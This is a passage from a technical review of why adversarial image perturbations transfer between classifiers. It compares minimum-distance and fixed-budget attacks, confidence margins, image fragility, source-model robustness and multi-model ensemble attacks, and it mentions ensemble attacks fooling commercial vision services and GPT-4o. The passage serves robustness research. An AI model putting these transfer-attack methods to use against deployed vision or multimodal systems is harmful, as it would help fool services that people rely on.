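A perturbation longer than the margin doesn't have to point straight at the boundary, so an attacker has more directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues proved that up to 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions can all have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient, as long as the input has at least that many dimensions.

If a model's decision boundary is flat, a perturbation exactly as long as the margin (the input's distance from the boundary) can reach the boundary in only one direction, straight toward it. A perturbation three times as long needs a cosine of only 1/3 with that direction, so nine mutually perpendicular directions can work. Some of those nine may well fool another model too, but a minimum-distance attack is limited to the single direction, even if that direction doesn't work on the other model.

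Tramèr and colleagues counted such directions on real networks by building perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 5 on one MNIST network (the source) and testing them on a deeper one (the target). On average, 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions, with the norm kept at 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The working perturbations therefore fill a broad region rather than a few isolated lines.

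Two convolutional networks shared much less. The source had 15 such directions on average, and only about two transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. A norm of 5 is a large change for a digit, with an RMSD of 46 steps out of 255. The experiment shows how many directions are available to a large perturbation, but Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat the count near the minimum size.

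### Nearly perpendicular gradients on photographs

The gradients are far less aligned for networks trained on photographs. Liu and colleagues computed the gradients of their five ImageNet networks on the same pictures and measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks. The average cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Even the three ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, had average cosines of only 0.03 to 0.04 with one another.

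These values are small but still well above chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely.

A rough calculation shows why these networks can still fool one another. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 norm of 0.32 to change the label, which is an RMSD of about 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a target has a margin of that size and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.02, a perturbation along the source's gradient has to be 50 times as long as the margin, an RMSD of about 8. Liu and colleagues used a much larger RMSD of about 23, and their gradient steps fooled the other networks on about 80% of pictures. Large perturbations can therefore transfer even when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, but perturbations near the minimum size are very unlikely to.

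The calculation assumes that the boundaries are flat over 50 times the margin, which is doubtful. To map the boundaries, Liu and colleagues plotted the five networks' labels on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. For each network, the correctly labeled images formed a limited area around the original, and the outlines of the five areas matched closely. Along VGG-16's gradient, the labels from all three ResNets first changed to "orange".

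Two networks can have boundaries of similar shape even where their gradients are nearly perpendicular, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. Over larger distances the overall shape of the boundary matters more, and the networks seem to share that shape.

VGG-16's area also had a small hole, close to the original photograph, where the network gave a wrong label. None of the other four networks had this hole. A minimum-distance attack on VGG-16 could stop there, since it is the nearest place where the label is wrong, and the example would then fool none of the other four. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why small perturbations exist but transfer badly. They saw the hole in one plane for one photograph, which doesn't show that such holes are common.

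### When the search fits the source too closely

Researchers say an attack overfits when it relies on a quirk of its source model, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data and does badly on new data.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained six kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, each in a complex and a simple version. For the neural networks, only the simple version had a penalty on large weights. They trained the source and target models on different images and used a fixed L2 budget for all attacks.

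For every kind of source model they attacked, the simple version produced examples that transferred better, even when the sources had only a fifth of the training data. The complex models' loss also varied more from one training set to another, and examples from sources with more variable loss transferred less. The better a source's gradients lined up with a target's, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct attack on the target. Tests on Android malware gave the same main results.

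The complex source models were also easier to fool with a small perturbation. According to Demontis and colleagues, abrupt changes in these models' loss create errors close to the original picture. These errors depend on the training data, so the abrupt changes explain both why a small perturbation is enough to fool the source model and why it fails to transfer.

This study recommends fixed-budget attacks for transfer but doesn't compare them with minimum-distance ones. Its models were also very small, and its neural networks had two hidden layers. Mao and colleagues report that such a network reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten classes of photographs. When they varied the depth of larger source networks, the shallowest did not transfer best. VGG-16 raised the misclassification rate of commercial services by about 8 points compared with the shallower VGG-11, while VGG-13 and the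 deeper VGG-19 made practically no difference. Depth is not the same as the complexity that Demontis and colleagues varied, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also attribute this failure to an uneven loss surface. If the loss rises and falls over very short distances, the gradient at one point mostly reflects these local bumps, which another model doesn't share. They propose averaging the gradient over nearby points so that the bumps cancel out.

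Their comparison of attacks shows overfitting more directly. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the networks labelled correctly and attacked them with FGSM and a five-step iterative version, both with an L-infinity budget of 15 out of 255. The table shows the target error rate in percent, first for FGSM and then for the iterative attack. DenseNet-121 is a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

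| Source model | to VGG-13 | to VGG-16 | to ResNet-18 | to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | – | 59 → 91 | 36 → 27 | 19 → 16 |
| VGG-16 | 62 → 91 | – | 35 → 26 | 21 → 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 52 → 58 | 45 → 52 | – | 41 → 49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 48 → 59 | 41 → 58 | 49 → 64 | – |

With a VGG source, the extra steps greatly improved transfer to the other VGG network but reduced transfer to every other network. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because the extra steps would fit the perturbation to features of the source that only a similar network shares. But with a ResNet or DenseNet source, the extra steps improved transfer to every target, so fitting the source more closely doesn't always reduce transfer.

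The table also shows that transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other. With the iterative attack, examples made on DenseNet-121 raised VGG-13's error rate to 59%, but examples made on VGG-13 raised DenseNet-121's error rate to only 16%. Wu and colleagues argue that similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions.

In the linear model, transfer between two networks can be somewhat asymmetric because their margins can differ, even though the cosine is the same both ways. But if VGG-13 had much smaller margins than DenseNet-121, it would be much easier to fool from any source. ResNet-18 examples fooled VGG-13 in 58% of cases and DenseNet-121 in 49%, a far smaller difference. The VGG networks seem instead to have been poor sources because their perturbations pointed in directions that other architectures did not share.

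That may not be true of VGG networks in general. Liu and colleagues found that examples from VGG-16 transferred well, and Su and colleagues found the same for the whole VGG family. Wu and colleagues used VGG networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Batch normalisation might explain the difference, but none of these studies tested that.

### Going further past the source's boundary

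If minimum-distance examples fail on a second model because the attack stops too early, continuing it should help them transfer. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, an attacker can do this by raising κ, the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed every other label's score.

In the toy example, the first classifier's score of 10 is the correct label's lead. With κ = 0, the attack only has to reduce this to zero, which takes a perturbation of length 2. With κ = 5, it has to reach −5, which takes a length of 3. The longer perturbation reduces the second classifier's score from 10 to −4.4, so the example transfers. Any κ above about 0.42 would have been enough for transfer. For a linear source model, raising κ lengthens the perturbation without changing its direction.

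Carlini and Wagner tried this on two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training digits. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of examples that transferred rose linearly to nearly 100%, and it stayed there up to κ = 40. They then used a target network trained with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities to make it harder to attack. Transfer to this target reached 100% only at κ = 40.

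These results show that an attack that barely transfers can transfer almost perfectly at a higher κ. They don't separate the effect of confidence from that of perturbation size, because a higher κ usually requires a larger perturbation and Carlini and Wagner plotted transfer only against κ. In *TREND*, raising κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but also increased the L2 and L-infinity norms. *TREND* advises against using DeepFool for transfer attacks, since raising the confidence of DeepFool's examples would conflict with its aim of finding the smallest perturbation.

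Raising κ, the confidence margin in the Carlini-Wagner attack, helps transfer less on photographs than on MNIST digits. Su and colleagues found that it improved transfer between ImageNet networks only slightly and made the attack fail more often on the source network. The decision boundaries of two MNIST networks trained on similar digits are probably much better aligned than those of two ImageNet networks of different designs, so a longer perturbation built on one MNIST network also moves the image closer to the other's boundary.

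Mao and colleagues point out another problem with κ. It depends on the scale of the network's scores. In many networks, changing the weights can multiply the scores by ten without changing any labels. A lead of 2 then becomes a lead of 20 for the same image. Real networks do differ this much. Carlini and Wagner found that a measure of the total size of the scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, so a lead of 20 would be very large in the first and small in the second.

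As an alternative, Mao and colleagues measured the lead in probabilities, which the softmax function calculates from the scores. With only two labels, a score lead of 2 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, a probability lead of 0.76. A score lead of 10 gives a probability lead of 0.9999, and larger score leads give practically 1. The probability lead therefore differs between a narrow win and a clear one, but hardly at all among clear wins.

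They computed both leads for the examples from all nine attacks that they had sent to the four commercial services. They sorted the examples into five groups by each measure and checked whether the groups with larger leads fooled the services more often. The trend was clear for the probability lead (p = 0.002) but not for the raw lead (p = 0.303). After adjustment for the number of variables, a regression on the probability lead explained 82% of the variation between groups, compared with 65% for the raw lead.

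The comparison is less decisive than the p-values suggest. With only five groups on each of four services, the regression had little data to fit. The estimated slope for the raw lead was half that for the probability lead, but its 95% interval included the other slope. The regression also did not control for perturbation size. Minimum-distance attacks produce both narrow leads and small perturbations, so some of the apparent effect of confidence could be due to size.

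Mao and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at different values of κ and sent the results to Amazon's and Baidu's services. A higher κ did not always help. With one of the four source networks, raising it from 60 to 200 left the rate on Amazon's service unchanged, and the attack succeeded on fewer pictures within its step limit. The probability lead is already close to 1 at a κ of 60, which would explain the unchanged rate. Moving well past the boundary therefore helps an attacker, but pushing the source model's confidence ever higher may add nothing.

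### Small shared perturbations that the search misses

Even when the smallest perturbation for one model fails on another, a slightly larger one may exist that fools both. Take two linear models with margins of 1 whose boundary normals have a cosine of *c*. An attacker who can see only the source has to follow its normal for a distance of 1/*c* to reach the target's boundary. An attacker who can see both models can aim between the two normals, and needs a length of only

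$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

| Cosine *c* | Length needed along the source's normal | Shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.40 |

The last row has about the cosine that Liu and colleagues measured on photographs. At that cosine, a perturbation 40% longer than the minimum would fool both models, but a search on one model would have to go 50 times as far. The difficulty may therefore be in finding small transferable perturbations, and attackers address it by building their examples on several source models at once.

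Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which adversarial examples found on one model fail completely on another. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and gradient-based adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in the training pictures, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

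The linear model can't use this mark, because neither pixel alone indicates the class. The quadratic model can multiply the two values and get the class from the sign of the product. After training on the marked digits, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

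So adversarial examples made for one accurate model can fail on another, even when both are vulnerable. The marked digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural image dataset behaves this way.

For ordinary digits, some shared perturbations are easy to find without attacking any model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted each digit along that difference towards the other class. Earlier work by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard implies that this shift fools any sufficiently accurate linear classifier. The table shows how a shift with an L2 norm of 4 affected four kinds of model.

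| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved that the shift must work under certain conditions. A neural network consists of a last layer, which is a linear classifier, and earlier layers, which turn the picture into a list of features. The proof requires that the last layer's weights point roughly along the difference between the two classes' average features, and that shifting the picture shifts the features in roughly the same way. The convolutional network did not meet the second requirement but still mislabelled 24% of the shifted digits.

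The guarantee is weak, because the shift need only have a nonzero probability of fooling the model. The shift also has a norm of 4, more than twice the 1.64 needed to reach a neural network's boundary in the ten-digit experiment, and some of the shifted pictures show a faint trace of the other digit. Here the perturbation that works on every kind of model is larger than one tailored to a single network.

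*TRS* (2021), a paper on ensembles that resist transfer, gives a theoretical result for a different sense of "small", in which the altered pictures, taken together, are statistically hard to tell from ordinary ones. If two models make few errors on ordinary pictures, their boundaries remain close for these altered pictures as well.

If each model is wrong on 2% of ordinary pictures, they can disagree on at most 4% of them. The paper measures the difference between ordinary and altered pictures by the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any event can have between the two groups. If that distance is 0.1, the models can disagree on at most 14% of the altered pictures (4% plus 10%), so nearly everything that fools one would also fool the other.

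This result favours perturbations that make a picture resemble an ordinary member of another class, such as changes that turn a 4 into a plausible 9. It gives little reason to expect a perturbation to transfer just because it is small. A faint pattern can have a tiny L2 norm and still never occur in an ordinary photograph. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and the result no longer limits how often the models disagree.

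## Do images and models that need smaller perturbations give more transferable examples?

Images that need smaller perturbations tend to give more transferable examples, but source models that need smaller perturbations mostly give less transferable ones. Neither result shows that shrinking a given perturbation helps it transfer, because each compares different images or different networks.

### Fragile and sturdy pictures

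The main evidence about images comes from *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. The study used seven ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, two vision transformers (ViT-B and the larger ViT-L), and SqueezeNet, which has very few parameters. The researchers attacked only the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven networks classified correctly.

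They ran PGD and MI-FGSM for 50 steps with an L-infinity limit of 38/255, and Carlini-Wagner with a κ of 20. After each step they tested the altered picture on the other six networks, and for each network they kept the smallest perturbation that fooled it. With seven source networks and six targets for each, one attack could transfer up to 42 times per picture. In total, 825,005 examples transferred, about a third of the maximum. MI-FGSM produced 535,775 of them, PGD 173,542 and Carlini-Wagner 115,688.

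Images whose examples transferred more often tended to need smaller perturbations to transfer. The correlation between an image's number of transfers and the L2 norm of its smallest transferring perturbation was −0.61 for PGD, −0.70 for Carlini-Wagner and −0.64 for MI-FGSM. Correlations with the L-infinity norm were similar.

Part of this correlation follows from how the study measured size. Suppose the size needed for each transfer were a random number between 0 and 10, regardless of the picture. The smallest size would then average 5 for pictures with one transfer and 1 for pictures with nine. The correlation would be negative even though no picture was easier than another.

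A separate test confirms that the pictures differ. The researchers altered each picture without gradients, by adding two kinds of random noise or by shifting all its pixel values equally, within the same limit of 38. After these changes, 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures were mislabeled by at least one network. The study calls these pictures fragile, and this report calls the other 9,410 sturdy. The table gives each group's average transfer rate over the 42 pairs.

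| Attack | Fragile pictures | Sturdy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36% | 9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 24% | 5% |
| MI-FGSM | 76% | 58% |

Some transfers on fragile pictures may not depend on a weakness the networks share. If random noise makes SqueezeNet mislabel a picture, an adversarial perturbation of similar size may do so too, whichever network it came from. Fragility also depends heavily on the network. One kind of noise changed SqueezeNet's label on 7,027 pictures but ViT-L's on 544.

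### Pictures that a network is unsure about

The study also looked for a way to recognise fragile pictures without altering them. It used the ratio of a network's second-highest probability to its highest as a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 0.5 if a network gives "whale" 60% and "shark" 30%, and about 0.01 if it gives them 98% and 1%. The table shows how this ratio correlated with transfer and with the perturbation size needed.

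| Attack | Correlation with number of transfers | With L2 norm needed | With L-infinity norm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.58 | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.57 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.42 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

Images with two close candidates for the label therefore transferred more often and needed smaller perturbations. One minus the highest probability predicted transfer about equally well (0.43 to 0.61). A measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole set of probabilities with the correct answer, predicted transfer less well (0.29 to 0.33).

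The supplement to *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* groups the images by this ratio. The next table covers examples built on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet. The sizes are average L2 norms for the examples that transferred, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | PGD transfer rate | PGD size | MI-FGSM transfer rate | MI-FGSM size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
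| Surest tenth | 5.6% | 9.6 | 90.3% | 25.3 |
| Surest quarter | 13.0% | 9.3 | 92.2% | 22.6 |
| All | 47.8% | 7.3 | 96.2% | 16.8 |
| Least sure quarter | 86.6% | 6.0 | 98.5% | 10.8 |
| Least sure tenth | 94.0% | 4.7 | 99.5% | 8.1 |

The MI-FGSM columns are the study's best evidence that some pictures need smaller perturbations than others. They cover a single pair of networks, so a picture that transfers often doesn't get extra chances to produce a small perturbation. Nearly every picture transferred, so the averages leave few out. The tenth of pictures with the highest confidence still needed perturbations three times as long as the tenth with the lowest.

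### Needing less to transfer, or needing less to fool the source

These sizes measure how much an image had to change to fool the target model, whereas the selection claim is about how much it must change to fool the source model and whether the resulting example then transfers.

When decision boundaries are flat, an image that is closer to both networks' boundaries needs a smaller perturbation, but that perturbation isn't necessarily more likely to transfer. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the source network's boundary and 1.2 units from the target's, and the cosine between the two boundaries' normals is 0.9. The minimum-distance perturbation for the source has length 1 and moves the image 0.9 units towards the target's boundary, so it fails to transfer. If a more fragile image is half as far from both boundaries, the perturbation has length 0.5 and moves the image 0.45 units towards the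 target's boundary, which is 0.6 units away, so it also fails.

With a fixed budget of 1, however, both pictures move 0.9 towards the target's boundary. That still isn't enough for the first picture to cross it, but is more than enough for the second. Fragile pictures transfer better here because the same perturbation is larger relative to their margins.

All three attacks in the study went well beyond what was needed to fool the source network, so this effect probably explains much of the result. The study therefore shows that some pictures are easier to attack through another network, but not that their minimum-distance examples transfer better.

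Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, come closer to testing minimum-distance examples. They trained one source network and 100 target networks on MNIST, all with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each of 1,000 digits, they built 100 different adversarial examples with an attack that moves along the source's decision boundary, so the examples lie very close to it. They counted how many targets each example fooled.

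On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. The standard deviation of that share was 18 percentage points over all examples, but only 2 points among examples made from the same digit. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations were 45 and 19 points. So the choice of starting image affected transfer more than the choice among the 100 perturbations. Katzir and Elovici did not compare perturbations by size, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the digits whose examples transferred best also needed the smallest perturbations.

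### Easy for which model?

An image that is easy to attack on one kind of model may not be easy to attack on another. Katzir and Elovici also tested their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, and the examples fooled 74% of the forests on average. The share of networks that an example fooled had a correlation of only 0.24 with the share of forests it fooled.

Whether an image yields a transferable example also depends on the source model. Mamede and colleagues used two attacks on 2,000 manipulated images and 60 deepfake detectors. Examples made on one detector fooled another for an average of 7% of images with one attack and 20% with the other. When they pooled the examples from the other 59 detectors and both attacks, at least one example fooled the target detector for an average of 96% of images.

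Mao and colleagues looked at pictures that the source network mislabels before any attack. In every comparison they ran on commercial services, altered versions of these pictures were misclassified at least as often as altered versions of other pictures. Mao and colleagues suggest that such pictures lie closer to the theoretical border between classes, and they advise attackers to prefer them.

This result fits the selection claim, since the source model misclassifies these pictures without any perturbation. But the services may have mislabelled some of them without an attack too, and the misclassification rate includes those errors.

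An attacker can exploit these differences between pictures without measuring any perturbation. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested each example on several of their own models and sent the target only those that fooled the most models. In their tests, this raised the transfer rate from about 20% to nearly the highest rate any selection could have reached.

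### How much a random sample can mislead

Most researchers test attacks on a sample of ImageNet pictures, often 1,000. The source-image study drew 10,000 random samples of that size to see how much the choice of images matters. For the same attack and networks, the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Average perturbation sizes differed by up to 1.01 in L2 norm and 8/255 in L-infinity norm. One pair of networks in the supplement varied slightly more, with PGD examples from AlexNet fooling SqueezeNet at rates from 41.2% to 54.8%.

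These are the extremes of 10,000 draws, and chance alone would produce a range about this wide. When the true rate is near 48%, the rates in random samples of 1,000 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such samples should be about 12 points apart, while two samples typically differ by about 2. A random sample of 1,000 is usually enough to detect a large difference between attacks. Choosing pictures deliberately can change the rate far more, as the gap between 5.6% and 94.0% in the table above shows.

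### How larger perturbations can seem to transfer worse

Pooling different pictures can hide the benefit of a larger perturbation, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker makes 100 examples in each of these four cases:

| Pictures | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 60% | 80% | – |
| Sturdy | – | 20% | 40% |
| Both groups together | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Doubling the perturbation adds 20 points in each group, but the bottom row falls because the mix of pictures changes. All the examples at size 2 come from fragile pictures, and all those at size 8 come from sturdy ones. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that larger perturbations transfer worse. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

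Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works on each image, so images that are easier to misclassify get smaller perturbations. A plot of transfer against perturbation size therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of the image. A budget sweep avoids this problem by testing every image at the same perturbation sizes.

### Source models that need larger perturbations

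The evidence mostly contradicts the claim that source models needing smaller perturbations give more transferable examples. Rozsa and colleagues tested eight ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones generally needed larger perturbations and produced examples that transferred better. AlexNet, which mislabelled 43% of ordinary photographs, produced examples that almost never fooled another network. The ResNets mislabelled 25% to 27%, and their examples transferred most widely.

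The flat-boundary picture predicts this, because even the shortest perturbation that fools a source with large margins is long, so it can also cross the boundaries of less robust targets. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fits the same pattern.

Rozsa and colleagues only assume that perturbation size is the reason, and their networks differed in other ways. Three of the eight were ResNets, so each ResNet had two closely related networks among its targets, while AlexNet had none. Comparing transfer in both directions between two related networks removes this advantage. ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, and its sign-step examples fooled ResNet-50 12.1% of the time, against 8.0% in the other direction. The more accurate of the two GoogLeNets was also the slightly better source. The alignment between two networks is the same in both directions,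 so something else must cause the difference, and perturbation size is a plausible cause.

The source network's accuracy could also affect transfer. The study of 19,025 pictures helps separate the effect of accuracy from that of perturbation size, because its least accurate networks sometimes received the largest perturbations. The table gives each source network's average transfer rate to the other six.

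| Source model | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18% | 35% |
| SqueezeNet | 12% | 8% |
| VGG-16 | 18% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 11% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24% | 12% |
| ViT-B | 26% | 9% |
| ViT-L | 33% | 12% |

The more modern networks were better sources with PGD, but AlexNet was by far the best with Carlini-Wagner. Larger perturbations may explain this. In the supplement, AlexNet's Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled SqueezeNet had an average L2 norm of 8.4, while those from DenseNet-121 and ViT-L that fooled other networks averaged about 3. Getting the wrong label's score 20 points ahead probably takes a much larger change on AlexNet. With PGD, where AlexNet had no such lead, the corresponding averages were all between 6.9 and 7.5. A less accurate source can therefore transfer better if its perturbations are larger, although these averages cover only a few pairs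 of networks.

Mao and colleagues also found that accuracy alone doesn't make a network a good source of transferable examples. Pretraining their source networks on all of ImageNet made them about 5 percentage points more accurate, but it lowered the misclassification rate on commercial services by about 2 points. The matching rate rose by about 2 points.

### Source models at a fixed budget

If robust source models transfer better because their perturbations are larger, their advantage should shrink or disappear when every source has the same perturbation budget. Recent work on source models mostly uses a fixed budget, so its results can be used to test this explanation.

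In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks with ordinary source models and with defended ones, which usually take a larger perturbation to fool. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Against ordinary targets, the ordinary sources lowered accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended source on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, the defended sources did better, but the weakest of them led by only 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model as sources, and concluded that the degree of robustness mattered little. So at a fixed budget, a source that resembles the target is often better, but one that needs larger perturbations isn't generally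 better. Slightly robust sources may behave differently from these heavily defended ones.

Mamede and colleagues also found that resemblance between detectors matters at a fixed budget. They compared pairs of detectors that matched in all measured respects but one. With AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 points. With their Carlini-Wagner variant, sharing the same earlier training raised it by 21 points. They matched the pairs because simple averages can mislead when groups differ in several ways at once, as in the invented table.

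*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly source models were biased toward simple patterns. With FGSM and PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the source models with the strongest bias gave the most transferable examples. One exception suggested that making a source model more robust can reduce transfer.

### An experiment that could settle the cause

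These correlations don't show how changing only the size of a perturbation would affect transfer. Testing that requires comparing perturbations of different sizes on the same image. The experimenter would find the smallest perturbation that fools the source model, scale it to 1.5, 2 and 4 times that size without changing its direction, and test every version on many target models. Any change in transfer for a given image could then come only from the size. Random noise of the same sizes would control for ordinary damage to the image.

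The same data could test the selection claim by comparing how often pictures with small and large margins transfer at the same multiple of the source's margin, such as 1.5. If pictures with small margins transfer more often, small margins go with better agreement between the models. If the difference appears only when all perturbations have the same absolute size, fragile pictures transfer better simply because the perturbation takes them further past the boundary. Using one set of target models to identify fragile pictures and another to measure transfer would avoid a correlation that comes only from using the same models for both.

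To test source models, the experimenter would build adversarial examples from the same pictures on several networks, first at each network's minimum perturbation size and then at one common L2 norm. If perturbation size explains Rozsa and colleagues' result, examples from the more robust networks should lose most of their transfer advantage at the common norm. Szegedy and colleagues ran part of this experiment, as did Katzir and Elovici, but neither group compared pictures by the perturbation size they needed.

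## Can a small perturbation be made to transfer well?

A small perturbation can transfer better than a larger one if its direction fools many models. Attackers find such directions by building examples on several networks at once, or by training a source network whose weaknesses other networks share. They can also use a separate network to decide how large each perturbation has to be. Where researchers have varied the maximum perturbation size in these improved attacks, transfer still rises with size, so small size is not what makes a perturbation transfer well.

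### Several source models at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They used the same five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs as in their other tests, held out one network as the target, and built the examples on the other four. Their untargeted attack lowers the average probability that the four networks give to the true label. In each of 100 rounds, it computes one update per network and adds all four updates to the picture.

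The resulting perturbations had an average RMSD of 17.2 to 17.8, about a quarter less than the 22.5 to 23.8 of the single-source examples. The held-out network labelled at most 6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 5% to 39% for the larger single-source perturbations. The table shows these accuracies as target error rates, in percent.

| Held-out target | Four sources, RMSD about 17 | Best single source, RMSD about 23 | Worst single source, RMSD about 23 |
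|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 81 | 61 |
| ResNet-101 | 99 | 87 | 62 |
| ResNet-50 | 98 | 83 | 66 |
| VGG-16 | 94 | 81 | 79 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 95 | 82 |

Against GoogLeNet, the ensemble of four networks did no better than VGG-16 alone, though its perturbation was smaller. Against the other four targets, it beat the best single source by 12 to 19 points. Three of the five networks are ResNets, so when the target is a ResNet, two of the four sources are too. This similarity can't fully explain the gain, because none of the sources is closely related to VGG-16 and the ensemble still fooled it on 94 of 100 pictures.

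A calculation with flat boundaries shows how an ensemble helps. Suppose that each network's shortest direction to its boundary combines a part that all networks share with a private part, and that the private parts of different networks are perpendicular. A search on one network follows both parts. Averaging the directions of *k* networks keeps the shared part at full strength, while the private parts partly cancel, much as independent errors do in an average. If *c* is the cosine between any two networks' directions and every margin is 1, a perturbation along the average direction reaches the boundary of a new network at a length of

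$$\frac{1}{c}\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{k}}$$

| Number of source models *k* | Length needed if *c* = 0.5 | Length needed if *c* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 26 |
| 16 | 1.46 | 14 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 | 7 |

At a cosine of 0.02, which is typical of the ImageNet networks, using four sources roughly halves the length needed to transfer. Real boundaries curve, so the exact figures mean little, but the calculation also explains why minimum-distance attacks still transfer poorly when they use an ensemble. With *c* = 0.5, the shortest perturbation that reaches all four source boundaries has a length of 1.26. Reaching a fifth network's boundary in the same direction takes a length of 1.58, so an attack that stops as soon as it fools the ensemble would still fall short.

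Using an ensemble also keeps the attack from stopping at an irregularity in one network's boundary, such as the small hole that Liu and colleagues found near a photograph, inside the region VGG-16 classifies correctly. A picture in that hole fools only VGG-16. If the other three networks are still sure of the true label, that label's average probability across the four networks is about 75%, so the attack keeps changing the picture.

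For targeted transfer, the gain was larger. At an RMSD of about 30, the held-out network gave the chosen label to 11% (GoogLeNet) to 46% (ResNet-50) of the examples, compared with at most 5% of single-source examples of that size. The many small steps seem to be necessary. When Liu and colleagues took one gradient step on the ensemble, its targeted examples transferred no better than those from a single network. They point out that a straight line passes through few label regions. In the plane they mapped around one photograph, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

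They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own labels and unknown training data. They judged from the returned labels that the service was misled by 57% of the examples built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on an ensemble of four networks. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 2% of the VGG-16 examples and 18% of the ensemble examples. The ensemble's perturbations were larger in this test, with an RMSD of about 31 against 24, which may explain some of the increase in misleading examples. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the increase in labels close to the chosen one, since larger perturbations built on a single network had not made chosen labels transfer between the ImageNet networks.

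Liu, Chen and colleagues later used many more source models in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They found that transfer keeps improving as the ensemble grows, on ordinary classifiers, defended classifiers and models that process both images and text. With enough source models, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o.

An attacker who has only one network can imitate an ensemble by varying the picture. Gu and colleagues describe several such attacks, all meant to avoid overfitting to the source. One randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. Doing this more often makes the examples transfer better, though they fool the source slightly less often. Another divides all the pixel values by 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combines the gradients from these darker copies. The network's loss is usually about the same on each copy, so the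 copies act like slightly different models for the same task.

### A separate budget for each picture

A fixed perturbation size is too large for some pictures and too small for others. The right size depends on how far the picture is from the target model's decision boundary, which the attacker can't measure. In their 2021 work on minimum-norm perturbations, Liu, Zhang and Zhang estimate the right size with a validation model, a network that the attack never uses to compute gradients.

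They first divide the available networks into training models and validation models. They then choose a maximum budget ε and a number of stages *K*, and in stage *k* run an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the training models with the budget

$$\varepsilon_k=\frac{k}{K}\,\varepsilon$$

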